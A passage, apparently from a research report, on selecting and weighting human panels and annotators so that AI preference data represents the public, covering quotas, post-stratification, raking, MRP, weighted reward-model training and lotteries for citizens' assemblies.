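The table applies the five tests to nine characteristics. The entries on disclosure and fairness rest more on judgment than on direct evidence.

| Characteristic | Predicts judgments | Predicts who takes part | Population figures | Disclosure | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, on offensiveness | Yes, online panels often skew young | Census | Easy | Rarely disputed |
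| Gender | Weakly | Varies by country and platform | Census | Easy | Rarely disputed |
| Race | Yes, on offensiveness | Varies by platform | Census in some countries | Some people decline | Disputed in some countries |
| Education | No sign on offensiveness | Strongly | Census | Easy to exaggerate | Rarely disputed |
| Region | Little evidence | Response is lower in deprived areas | Census | Easy | Familiar from elections |
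| Religion | Probably, on moral questions | Little evidence | Census in the UK, surveys in the US | Sensitive | Open to dispute |
| Party or past vote | Yes | Yes, on climate panels | Election results for votes | Some people decline or misremember | Familiar, but nonvoters need places |
| AI use | Probably | Probably, when recruitment is online | Surveys, which date quickly | Easy | Unfamiliar |
| Attitude to AI | Yes | Yes, when recruitment is online | Surveys, which date quickly | Easy to state and to fake | Open to dispute |

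Age, gender and region do well on the practical tests, which helps explain why organisers use them so often. The findings of OpenAI's grant teams about optimists suggest that attitude to AI does better on the two tests that determine whether matching corrects a bias. But censuses don't measure attitude to AI, so a developer would have to take its target from a random-sample survey and ask its volunteers an identically worded question.

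Past vote is a useful compromise because it predicts many opinions and has an official count. In their study of abortion policy, Fish and colleagues matched each sample of 100 Americans on gender and 2020 vote (Biden, Trump, third party or did not vote) because both are especially relevant to abortion. A quota based only on parties would leave out nonvoters, who are roughly a third of eligible Americans. The researchers excluded anyone under 22, who would have been too young to vote in 2020.

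They also matched the combinations of gender and vote, so that female Trump voters, for example, had the right number of places. They recruited 110 people for each sample and removed six or seven whose answers looked careless or machine-written. A team member who could not see the remaining answers then chose the final 100. People aged 25 to 44 were still overrepresented. If age affects views on abortion among people of the same gender and vote, the samples were biased despite the matching.

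Matching depends on people describing themselves accurately, and attempts to check can backfire. Pew Research Center (2026) tried to remove bogus respondents from an opt-in survey by matching people to voter files. This slightly increased the error because it removed mostly genuine respondents, such as people who had declined to give their name or address. A developer that demands proof of each characteristic may likewise lose the people most worried about privacy, whose views on AI probably differ from other people's.

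### Combinations of characteristics

Suppose a panel of 40 has to include 20 women and 10 people under 30. If young women make up an eighth of the population, five of them should be on the panel, but these quotas allow any number from none to ten. When few young women volunteer, the organisers can fill the places with young men and older women and still meet both quotas.

A panel can meet separate quotas for gender and age without including any young women. Whether this changes its verdict depends on how gender and age combine. Suppose 40 percent of older men, 50 percent of older women, 50 percent of young men and 60 percent of young women prefer response A. Being a woman adds 10 points at either age, and being young adds 10 points for either sex. Support is then 47.5 percent in the population and, on average, also 47.5 percent on a panel with no young women. But if 90 percent of young women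 prefer A, support rises to 51 percent in the population and stays at 47.5 percent on the panel. Separate quotas can therefore give the wrong average when a combination of traits produces views that the separate traits do not predict. Even when the average is right, the panel deliberates without hearing from young women.

Reserving places for every combination soon becomes impossible. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, imagine matching on age, income, education and location, each with five equal groups, and on gender, with two. If the traits are unrelated, each combination makes up the same share of the population, and a proportional panel that includes each one once needs

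$$5\times5\times5\times5\times2=1{,}250$$

people. If one of the five-group variables is replaced by ethnicity, with a minority of 10 percent, the rarest combinations are half as common. The minimum rises to $5^3\times10\times2=2{,}500$. For a minority of 1 percent it is 25,000.

These figures assume that organisers assign the places deliberately. A simple random draw of 1,250 people would miss any given combination 37 percent of the time, so it would leave out about 460 of the 1,250 combinations. One person also can't show how opinions differ among people like them. DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) allows 370 people for each of the 2,500 places, enough for a margin of error of about 5 points within each combination, for a total of 925,000 people.

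Few people think a panel needs anything close to a member from every combination of characteristics. In *How representative is it really?*, Redman, Spada and Peixoto disagree about what follows from the fact that this is impossible. Redman, who designs and runs deliberative panels, argues that random selection lets a panel's work reflect what the wider population would have done, even without every combination. Redman treats detailed resemblance as a separate political aim and argues that each community should decide how much of it to require. Spada and Peixoto reply that no form of matching can justify treating a panel of 70 or fewer as a statistical stand-in for the public.

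Redman is right that a fair lottery gives every combination of characteristics its share of seats on average, however small the panel. But that protection largely disappears when most people decline to take part, because young women who decline, for example, are missing from the pool before the lottery takes place.

Recruitment firms often advise choosing two or three "hard" targets, for which they match every combination, and treating the rest as "soft" targets, for which they adjust only the overall balance. In Spada and Peixoto's example, age, education and gender would make 50 combinations, so a panel of 50 has just enough people to cover each one. Spada and Peixoto see no clear benefit to representativeness from the soft targets and warn that these may introduce bias. That seems too pessimistic when the effects of different traits add up, as in the first version of the example above.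 Organisers should save the hard targets for traits whose combinations they expect to matter.

### Quotas on opinions

An organiser can also reserve places according to what people already think about the topic. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly that met in 2020, selected 110 people on six demographic and geographic criteria and on how concerned they were about climate change. It used poll results to estimate the population's level of concern.

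| Concern about climate change | Places in proportion to the population | Places given | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 57.0 | 54 | −3.0 |
| Fairly concerned | 36.5 | 36 | −0.5 |
| Not very concerned | 10.2 | 16 | +5.8 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.6 | 3 | −2.6 |
| Other | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 |

The organisers reported that the two least concerned groups together had about three more members than their share of the population warranted. But the extra places all went to people who were "not very concerned". Those who were "not at all concerned" had three members instead of the expected five or six. A quota that merges moderate and firm sceptics can therefore overrepresent sceptics as a whole while underrepresenting the firmest ones. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting everyone with "some concerns" about AI as a critic.

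The case for quotas on attitudes is that opinions affect who volunteers, even among people of the same age or region. A case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, reports that Remain voters were slightly more likely than Leave voters to accept invitations to the Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, and concludes that recruiters need to match on attitudes to the topic as well as on demographics. *Are local Climate Assemblies politically representative of the macro-public they represent* (2024) found that Conservative voters were significantly underrepresented in a climate assembly in Herefordshire, England. In recruitment data for three other climate panels, Conservatives also volunteered less than supporters of left-leaning parties. AI enthusiasts may be similarly keen to join a panel on AI, and could dominate it without a quota.

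Opponents object that such a quota treats people's opinions as fixed, when the purpose of an assembly is to let them change. Involve found that members of Climate Assembly UK became more concerned about climate change during the assembly, and that their concern kept rising after it ended. Benadè and colleagues point out that organisers can't match a panel on informed opinions, because members form these only after hearing the evidence.

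This objection is weaker than it looks. A quota determines only who takes part, and the members of Climate Assembly UK changed their minds despite having been selected partly for their views. The starting mix also matters more if people influence one another, because a lone sceptic among 40 enthusiasts will have little chance of persuading anyone. The objection doesn't apply to annotators who rate responses without deliberating.

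A better reason for caution is that organisers have to choose which disagreement to balance. A panel balanced between optimists and pessimists about AI could still be lopsided on free speech, which might matter more when the panel considers how a chatbot should discuss abortion. People who know about the quota can also misstate their views to improve their chances of selection. DemNext's guide for organisers, *Before the assembly*, recommends matching on demographics and only "sometimes" on attitudes, depending on the context. The case for an opinion quota is fairly strong for an AI panel recruited online, because the pool already skews towards people who are optimistic about AI.

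### Giving some groups extra places

Climate Assembly UK chose 105 members to match the population as closely as possible and used another five places for groups that were very small or more likely to drop out. Northern Ireland, for example, had four members instead of three. The extra places make it less likely that a group will have nobody present. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of missing a weekend, a group with one member has a 10 percent chance of being absent, and a group with two has a 1 percent chance.

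The assembly sent 20 percent of its letters to the most deprived areas because it expected fewer replies from them. The extra invitations helped to fill the pool without giving those areas more than their share of the panel. openDemocracy's *Representing the whole EU and its parts* goes further and defends giving small countries extra places in a sample of the whole European Union. Each country's places would be based on its seats in the European Parliament, which gives small countries more seats per person than large ones. The essay concedes that following the Parliament involves "modest political compromises".

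Organisers may also give a group extra places because a decision affects its members much more than other people. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population and its support for a proposal is 30 points above everyone else's. Doubling its share of the panel to 20 percent raises the panel's overall support by 3 points. As with the religious minority discussed earlier, analysts can undo this with weights only when people answer separately. Organisers who want the group to have this extra influence should say so, because the panel is no longer meant to mirror the population on that point.

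People who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face barriers that no single quota captures. A disabled migrant on a low income, for example, may need an interpreter, transport and paid time off. The EU-funded project EU-CIEMBLY studies these intersecting disadvantages. According to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), the project warns that assemblies that ignore them risk reinforcing existing inequalities of power. It recommends addressing these disadvantages throughout an assembly, rather than treating them as a "recruitment checkbox", by providing childcare, transport, digital training and regular check-ins.

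According to Lopes's *EU-CIEMBLY Project*, the project's three pilots in 2026 all concerned housing but tried different approaches. Organisers in Colchester, England, designed the assembly jointly with the local community, while those in Cyprus changed how they recruited people and what the assembly discussed. The third, planned for November, was to be an online assembly just for people from across Europe who are deeply affected by housing problems.

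A separate assembly avoids having to fit every combination of characteristics into one panel, and its members don't have to argue as a small minority. A developer could ask such an assembly to identify harms and pass its findings to a panel matched to the general public. But the project issued its recommendations in September, before the third pilot was due to run, so the recommendations can't be based on evidence of how well that approach works.

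### Who should choose the variables

Statistics can show which characteristics predict opinions and participation, but not how much the absence of young women matters compared with the absence of people who distrust AI. Spada and Peixoto call the choice of characteristics political and think organisers should defend it on political grounds, such as the need to prioritise young people where earlier consultations failed to reach them. They warn that an assembly may lose legitimacy if its organisers can't justify the characteristics they chose.

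An AI company has an interest in which characteristics are chosen. It could match a panel to its customers' attitudes rather than the public's, and so reduce the number of sceptics while truthfully reporting that it had met every quota. An independent body, or a small panel drawn by lot beforehand, could choose them instead. Affected groups could also suggest characteristics that the organisers had overlooked.

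Whoever chooses the matching variables should publish them, the reasons for them and the source of each population figure before anyone knows how the panel will answer. But publishing the exact quotas before recruitment could let people falsely claim a rare combination of traits to improve their odds of selection. Better lottery algorithms reduce this risk but can't remove it. Organisers could therefore deposit the quotas with an independent auditor and release them once the panel is complete.

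## Can weighting repair a skewed group of contributors?

Organisers have to set quotas before they finish recruiting. A developer that already has answers from a skewed sample can instead weight them, counting some people's answers more heavily so that each group's influence matches its share of the target population. Weighting fails when a group's volunteers think differently from the rest of that group.

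### Post-stratification

The simplest method is post-stratification. Analysts split the population into groups, called cells, and look up each cell's share of the population. They divide that share by the cell's share of the sample to get the weight for everyone in the cell. They then multiply each answer by its weight and average the results.

Suppose groups A and B each make up half the population, but a sample of 100 contains 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. Each member of group A gets a weight of 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, and each member of group B gets 0.50/0.20, or 2.5. If, as in the earlier example, 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B prefer response X, then 56 + 8 = 64 of the 100 people prefer it. The weighted figure is

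$$\frac{56\times0.625+8\times2.5}{100}=\frac{35+20}{100}=55\%.$$

This matches the result from the balanced panel in that example.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on 20 people. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size from the weights, $w$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{100^2}{80\times0.625^2+20\times2.5^2}=64.$$

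Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 64, meaning the estimate is about as precise as one from 64 people who didn't need weighting. The margin of error grows from about 10 points to 12. A more skewed sample loses much more precision. With only five people from group B, each would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would be 19. Analysts sometimes cap large weights to limit this loss, but a cap leaves part of the original skew in place. If the sample contains nobody from group B, weighting cannot add that group's answers.

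### When the volunteers are atypical

Now suppose the 20 volunteers from group B were unusual, and true support in their group is 80 percent, not 40. True support in the whole population is then 75 percent. Weighting lowered the estimate from 64 percent to 55, which increased the error from 11 points to 20.

The unweighted estimate contained two errors. Group B was too small a part of the sample, which lowered the estimate by 3 points. Support among the B members who took part was also 40 points lower than in group B as a whole, and because they made up a fifth of the sample, this lowered the estimate by another 8 points. Weighting removes the first error but increases the second from 8 points to 20. If the figure for group A is right, weighting improves the estimate only when true support in group B is below 49 percent.

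Weighting therefore relies on the assumption that, within each cell, people who take part hold the same views on average as people who don't. In Meng's formula, it removes the correlation between participation and opinion that comes from differences between cells, but not the correlation within them. Analysts can't test the assumption with the sample alone. It is especially doubtful for older people in an online panel on AI. Those who sign up are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, and a large weight would make them stand for people who avoid computers.

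Demographic cells may be too broad to satisfy the assumption even in ordinary polling. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Pew Research Center describes two studies of opt-in surveys in which demographic weighting often did very little to reduce bias and sometimes made it worse.

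Weighting can also make a sample less representative if analysts choose the wrong target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month. AI users are younger and more educated than other adults, so weighting to the census would have made the sample look more like people who don't use AI. The researchers instead estimated the age and education of AI users and weighted to those figures. A developer also has to choose whether to weight to its users or the wider public, and the two sets of weights could lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

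### Raking

Post-stratification requires the population share of every cell. Analysts may know how many people are young and how many support each party, but not how many young people support each party. Raking needs only the separate totals. Analysts adjust the weights until the sample matches the first total, then adjust them to match the second. The second step usually disturbs the first match, so they repeat both steps until the sample matches all the totals.

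In the example below, the population is half female and 30 percent young. The sample of 100 has too many men and too many young people.

| | People in sample | Weighted number after matching sex | After then matching age | After repeating until both fit | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 40 | 28.6 | 18.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Young women | 10 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Older men | 30 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 30 | 1 |
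| Older women | 20 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 40 | 2 |

The final column matches both totals, but the combinations of age and sex may still be wrong. If half of all young people are women, there should be 15 young women in every 100 people, but raking leaves only 10 because it keeps the sample's association between age and sex, in which young people were mostly men. This can distort the result in the same way as separate quotas.

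### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Narrower cells make it more plausible that the participants in each one are typical, but they leave fewer people per cell. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which *Introduction to MRP* traces to a 1997 paper by Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little, is a way to deal with small cells. Analysts fit a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics. They use it to estimate the average answer in every cell, including cells with few or no respondents, and then weight those estimates by each cell's share of the population.

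The model combines a cell's own answers with a prediction based on similar people. Suppose a cell has two respondents who both prefer X, but the model predicts 55 percent support from their age, sex and education. If that prediction counts as much as ten people's answers, the estimate is (2 × 100 + 10 × 55)/12, or 62.5 percent. In a cell with 1,000 respondents, the prediction would hardly change the estimate.

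The best-known demonstration is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, which used a survey on Microsoft's Xbox gaming system before the 2012 American presidential election. Of the 345,858 respondents, 93 percent were male and 65 percent were under 30, compared with 47 percent and 19 percent of voters. Their raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. After they weighted the answers by these cells, their estimate of Barack Obama's support on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result.

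Two features of that survey would be hard to reproduce for AI. It was so large that it included about 24,000 women, even though they made up only 7 percent of respondents. More importantly, the researchers knew how people had voted four years earlier, which predicts their next vote very well, and exit polls provided population figures for those past votes. There is no comparable record of how people wanted chatbots to behave in the past. Without a strong predictor, the estimates for small cells would depend mostly on general demographics, which predict individual judgments of AI responses poorly.

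### How much bias weighting removes

The most systematic test of weighting on opt-in surveys is *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018). It compared answers from more than 30,000 interviews, drawn from three online panels, with 24 figures from high-quality federal surveys. Before weighting, the answers were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best method tested reduced the average error to about 6 points, removing only about 30 percent of the bias.

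The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographics reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points, while methods more complex than raking never gained more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made almost no difference. For questions about political engagement, the extra variables helped cut the error from 22.3 points to 10.6, but they made estimates about personal finances slightly worse. The researchers did not test MRP.

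Adding the political variables lowered measured support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, from 51 percent with demographic weighting alone to 46 percent. A developer that had not published its weighting plan in advance could therefore choose between two defensible sets of weights and report either majority or minority support.

Weighting methods also assume that people answer accurately. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that this is a poor assumption for opt-in surveys, which contain many inaccurate answers. Weighting can magnify the problem. If three of the 100 respondents in the first example were bogus and all claimed to belong to group B, they would make up 7.5 percent of the weighted sample.

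### Ranking models with census weights

Prolific, which recruited PRISM's participants, has used these methods to rank chatbots in its HUMAINE project. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

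The organisers recruited roughly equal amounts of data from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. This gave small groups enough data for separate estimates but also made the sample unrepresentative by design, and the weights restored the population's proportions. The statistical model gives each chatbot an overall skill, $\theta$, and an adjustment, $u$, for each group of raters. Its score for the population is

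$$\theta^{\text{pop}}=\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(\sum_g w_g u_g^{\text{age}}+\sum_g w_g u_g^{\text{ethnicity}}+\sum_g w_g u_g^{\text{politics}}\right),$$

where $w_g$ is a group's share of the population. A chatbot that appeals mainly to young people therefore gains less from their approval when the population is older.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Chance is unlikely to explain why age groups differed about twice as much, because it affects the political and ethnic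 rankings too, although some movement is inevitable when many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

These results support weighting by age when a company compares chatbots on a young online sample. They are less informative about moral disputes. Participants talked about whatever they liked, most often health, sport and technology, and 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie. The model also adds the three adjustments together, so it can't represent a view specific to, say, young Black conservatives. It does not adjust for gender or education, and everyone in the sample had signed up with Prolific. Prolific sells access to survey participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that demographic recruitment matters.

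### Weights in training

A developer can apply weights when it trains a reward model. The usual method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, counts every comparison equally. To weight people instead, the developer can maximise

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\log P(\text{choice } j \text{ of person } i),$$

where $w_i$ is a person's weight and $N_i$ is the number of comparisons they made. Dividing by $N_i$ stops prolific annotators from dominating, and $w_i$ corrects the mix of groups. In the example of groups A and B, weighting lowers the best-fitting gap between the scores of X and Y from 0.58 to 0.20.

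Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared weighting with selecting a panel, using 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 PRISM participants. They trained one version of a small Llama model on all the comparisons equally. They trained a second only on comparisons from a panel of 145 people who roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics. They trained a third on everyone's comparisons, but weighted each person by their chance of being chosen for such a panel. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, then ranked the versions' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed the 75 principles of the public constitution from Anthropic's experiment.

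The panel-trained model beat the unweighted one in 61.8 percent of comparisons, and the weighted model did so in 52.0 percent. Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing representativeness when collecting preferences works better than correcting for it afterwards. This is doubtful, because they also prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could produce. The two methods therefore have the same objective on average, and the weighted one uses far more data. They drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. To equalise the number of training steps, they also trained on the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times each, but on the full set only twice. When they shortened the panel's training to allow for this, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps shrank slightly.

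Even the small gain from weighting may not come from demographics, because the weighted version also stopped people who made more comparisons from having more influence. The panel had roughly American proportions of age, religion and education, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. People in other countries, such as Britain, also counted towards the American quotas.

Weighting may also matter less than other engineering choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups and found that, for every group, how well they matched depended mainly on which reward model was used. The comparison covered finished models that differ in many ways, so it does not show how weighting would change any one of them.

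### Proportional answers

Even with correct weights, a developer must still choose how a chatbot should respond when people disagree. If 55 percent prefer X, ordinary training with a weak penalty produces a chatbot that nearly always gives X. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives each response in rough proportion to the share of people who rank it first.

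Paired comparisons do not show everyone's first choice, so Kim and colleagues calculate, for each response, an upper limit on the share of people whose first choice it could be. This limit is the response's lowest share of support against any rival. For example, a response that loses to some rival by 55 to 45 can be the first choice of at most 45 percent of people. The chatbot then gives each response with a probability proportional to its limit.

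In an example with three responses, 45 percent of people rank them X, Z, Y, 35 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and 20 percent rank them Z, X, Y. The limits are 45 percent for X, 35 for Y and 55 for Z, so the chatbot gives X 33 percent of the time, Y 26 percent and Z 41 percent. Z's share exceeds the 20 percent who rank it first because majorities prefer it to X and to Y. A chatbot trained in the ordinary way, without a penalty for departing from the earlier model, would give Z every time.

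The proportional method makes less popular choices than ordinary training. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee every group some share of the answers and also always choose a response that beats all its rivals. A chatbot that used the proportional method could also, by chance, give different answers to two users who ask the same question about abortion.

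This method treats the people who supplied the comparisons as the "population", so applying it to the unweighted sample of 80 and 20 would make the chatbot give X 64 percent of the time instead of 55. The developer would still need demographic weights, but an error in them would do less damage, because a shift in estimated support from 51 to 49 percent would change the chatbot's answers by 2 percentage points instead of reversing them.

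### Choosing a jury

Developers can also weight contributors after training. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. The model learned to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury of 12, such as six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

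On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given people's groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from the individual histories, which fits the earlier evidence on predicting individual judgments.

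When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries changed 14 percent of the classifications. The moderators weren't trying to match a population. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving more seats to groups that are common targets of harassment. The developer still decides who gets seats, though jury learning makes that decision visible and easy to change.

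*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea to chatbots. Each juror is a small reward model that represents one person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared patterns. The jurors rank several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding a person may take as few as ten comparisons, according to research Freedman cites, so a developer could add members of a missing group without retraining the whole system. But the system learns the shared patterns from the original contributors, so if the missing group cares about something on which those people did not differ, no combination of the patterns will capture it. Freedman has tested the system only with simulated annotators.

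### Simulated respondents

Some researchers propose using language models to fill gaps in a sample. A developer describes a person to a model, such as a 70-year-old woman in a rural area without a degree, and asks how that person would answer. Simulated respondents cost almost nothing, and a developer can generate as many as it likes.

Simulating answers with a model does not solve the problem of atypical volunteers. If the model learned about group B from the 20 people in the sample, it would estimate the group's support at about 40 percent when the true figure was 80. Ten thousand simulated answers would reduce the apparent margin of error to 1 point but leave the 40-point error unchanged. The model's training text may contain more information about the group, but people who rarely take part in surveys may also write less online.

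Simulated opinions can be least accurate for the groups with the largest weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had models generate several perspectives within each demographic group and compared the results with real distributions of opinion. This reduced the error by 8 to 26 percent compared with an earlier method. But weighting the groups by population share worked less well than weighting them equally. The simulations were less accurate for larger groups, so correct population weights gave more influence to the worst estimates.

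Models also tend to portray the members of a group as more alike than they are. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) examines training that makes a model answer like a chosen group. The training data always ranks the group's most common answer above every other answer, even one that a large minority chose. If 55 percent of each group preferred X, a model that had fully learned this pattern would show everyone preferring X.

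Something similar happens when people get chatbots to answer surveys for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the answers suspected to come from a language model, 35 percent named someone connected with science, compared with 0.7 percent of the human answers. None of the suspected answers named an athlete or a religious figure, while about a tenth of the human answers did. The percentages suggest that there were only about 46 suspected answers, so chance could explain the missing athletes and religious figures, but the difference for science is much too large for that. Nobody had asked these models to imitate a particular person, and giving them a detailed description of one might produce more variety.

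A more promising approach supplements a limited number of human answers with AI predictions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with AI predictions for every comparison and replaces some of them with the person's real choice. The method replaces the predictions that seem worst, with extra priority for people whom the AI represents poorly and for any group the developer selects. Replacing 20 percent of the predictions closed 75 to 86 percent of the accuracy gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on the correct answers. However, the "correct" answers in these training experiments were also synthetic. The experiments show that the method can recover one set of artificial preferences efficiently, but not how well it would work with people.

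Answers from real people can also correct a simulation's average error. Suppose a model simulates an entire group and estimates that 55 percent support X. The developer then asks 200 members of the group, and 62 percent of them support X. The model had predicted 54 percent for those 200 people, so the developer adds the 8-point difference to the original estimate and gets 63 percent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It is sound if the 200 people are a random sample of the group, so the developer still has to recruit people who don't usually volunteer.

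### Weights compared with quotas

If the organisers in the first example had set a quota of 50 people from each group, they would have obtained the same 55 percent with an effective sample size of 100 instead of 64. But they would have needed 30 more volunteers from group B, the people who are hardest to recruit. Once the answers are in, weighting is better than discarding responses. Discarding 60 members of group A to leave 20 from each group would also balance the sample, but it would reduce the effective sample size to 40.

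Neither weighting nor quotas make volunteers typical of their groups. A quota filled with 50 B members like the original 20 would also have produced 55 percent when the true figure was 75. To fix this, the organisers would have to change how they recruit, for example by sending invitations to random addresses, paying people properly and following up with those who don't reply.

Weights are more flexible than quotas. A developer can calculate one set for its users and another for all adults, update them when a new census appears, or correct for a characteristic that nobody considered during recruitment. A sensible plan for a survey or an annotation project is to set quotas on the few characteristics that matter most, so that no group is tiny, and to use modest weights for the rest. An assembly needs representative members from the start, because weights can't bring a missing group into its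 discussions.

### Why weighted votes meet resistance

Pollsters routinely weight answers, but an assembly that weighted its members' votes would probably face strong objections. If the 100 people in the first example voted on a proposal that needed 60 percent support, it would pass with 64 unweighted votes but fail with 55 percent after weighting. Each member of group A would have a quarter of the voting power of each member of group B, although they had all attended the same meetings and heard the same evidence.

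A survey weight estimates how many people a respondent represents. A small weight does not harm the respondent, because the aim is to measure the opinion of the wider population. A vote, by contrast, gives a person a share in a decision, and equal votes express the members' equal standing. A member whose vote was weighted at 0.625 could reasonably complain of being penalised because too many similar people had volunteered.

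There is a case for weighting votes anyway. Spada and Peixoto point out that an election draws its legitimacy from everyone's right to vote, while an assembly chosen by lot relies on being representative. If that is the assembly's only claim to authority, a tally that better represents the public should have more authority than a simple count. But they also note that the members' answers stop being independent once they talk to one another. If the 20 B members persuade many of the A members, B views have already influenced the A votes, and multiplying the B votes by 2.5 no longer reconstructs what a balanced assembly would have decided. Unequal votes would also reward people for claiming to belong to an underrepresented group.

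Annotators are more like survey respondents than assembly members. They judge responses separately, and a developer hires them to provide evidence about other people's preferences rather than to govern on their own behalf. They have a weaker claim to equal influence than the people the chatbot will affect, and weighting the annotators' judgments can make those people's influence more equal. An assembly can keep governing separate from measuring preferences by giving its members equal votes on decisions and reporting a weighted survey of their private opinions alongside the results.

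## How is a citizens' assembly selected by lot?

Organisers can't easily weight an assembly's votes, so they have to make its membership representative before it meets. They first invite thousands of people at random, then hold a second lottery, subject to quotas, to choose the panel from those who accept. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5 percent accept, and some groups accept far more often than others. The second lottery therefore has to correct for the skew in this pool while staying as fair as possible to the people in it.

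### Sending the invitations

To give everyone the same chance of an invitation, organisers need a sampling frame that covers the whole population. The Nordic countries have central population registers. In Britain and the United States, organisers write to random households from postal lists, which cover rural areas and non-English-speaking households less well. In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers have to ask each one for access. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affected the national assembly on nutrition, whose organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters, involve no more than 80 municipalities, and give every resident an equal chance of receiving a letter.

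Survey researchers usually give residents an equal chance by choosing towns with probability proportional to population and contacting the same number of people in each, which here would be 250. A town with twice as many residents is twice as likely to be chosen, but each resident is then half as likely to receive one of its 250 letters, so everyone's overall chance is the same. This doesn't work for small places, because some German municipalities have as few as nine residents and many are reluctant to let organisers contact more than about a tenth of their population. If a village allows only 100 letters, it has to be two and a half times as likely to be chosen as it would be with 250 letters to give its residents an equal chance. Organisers also have to combine villages and cities so that every possible draw adds up to 20,000 letters. In the past, they gave up on meeting the exact numbers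 of letters and municipalities.

Gölz and colleagues developed algorithms that meet all these conditions. The simplest to explain sorts municipalities by size into "buckets" and draws one from each bucket, with probability proportional to population. Every municipality in a bucket would receive the same number of letters if drawn, so local officials know in advance how many to expect. The researchers tested the algorithms on data from the nutrition assembly, whose organisers had divided the country into 42 groups by federal state and town size, and found a workable lottery for every group. Before the draw, residents of every town have the same chance of receiving a letter, but most towns receive none, so a problem confined to a few towns could easily go unmentioned in the assembly.

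### Why an equal lottery reproduces the skew

Suppose organisers send 5,000 letters to each of two groups, A and B, which each make up half the population. If 4 percent of the people invited from A accept and 1 percent of those from B do, the pool contains 200 volunteers from A and 50 from B. An equal lottery for a panel of 50 gives every volunteer a 20 percent chance, so the panel will have 40 members from A and 10 from B on average. Group B gets a fifth of the places despite being half the population. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that real pools tend to contain too many older and highly educated people. An equal lottery would pass that skew on to the panel.

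A quota of 25 places for each group corrects the balance, but it makes the volunteers' chances unequal. Each of the 200 volunteers in group A has a 12.5 percent chance of a place, while each of the 50 in group B has a 50 percent chance. No lottery can fill both quotas and give all 250 volunteers the same chance.

The chances are equal, however, if we count from the moment the letters go out:

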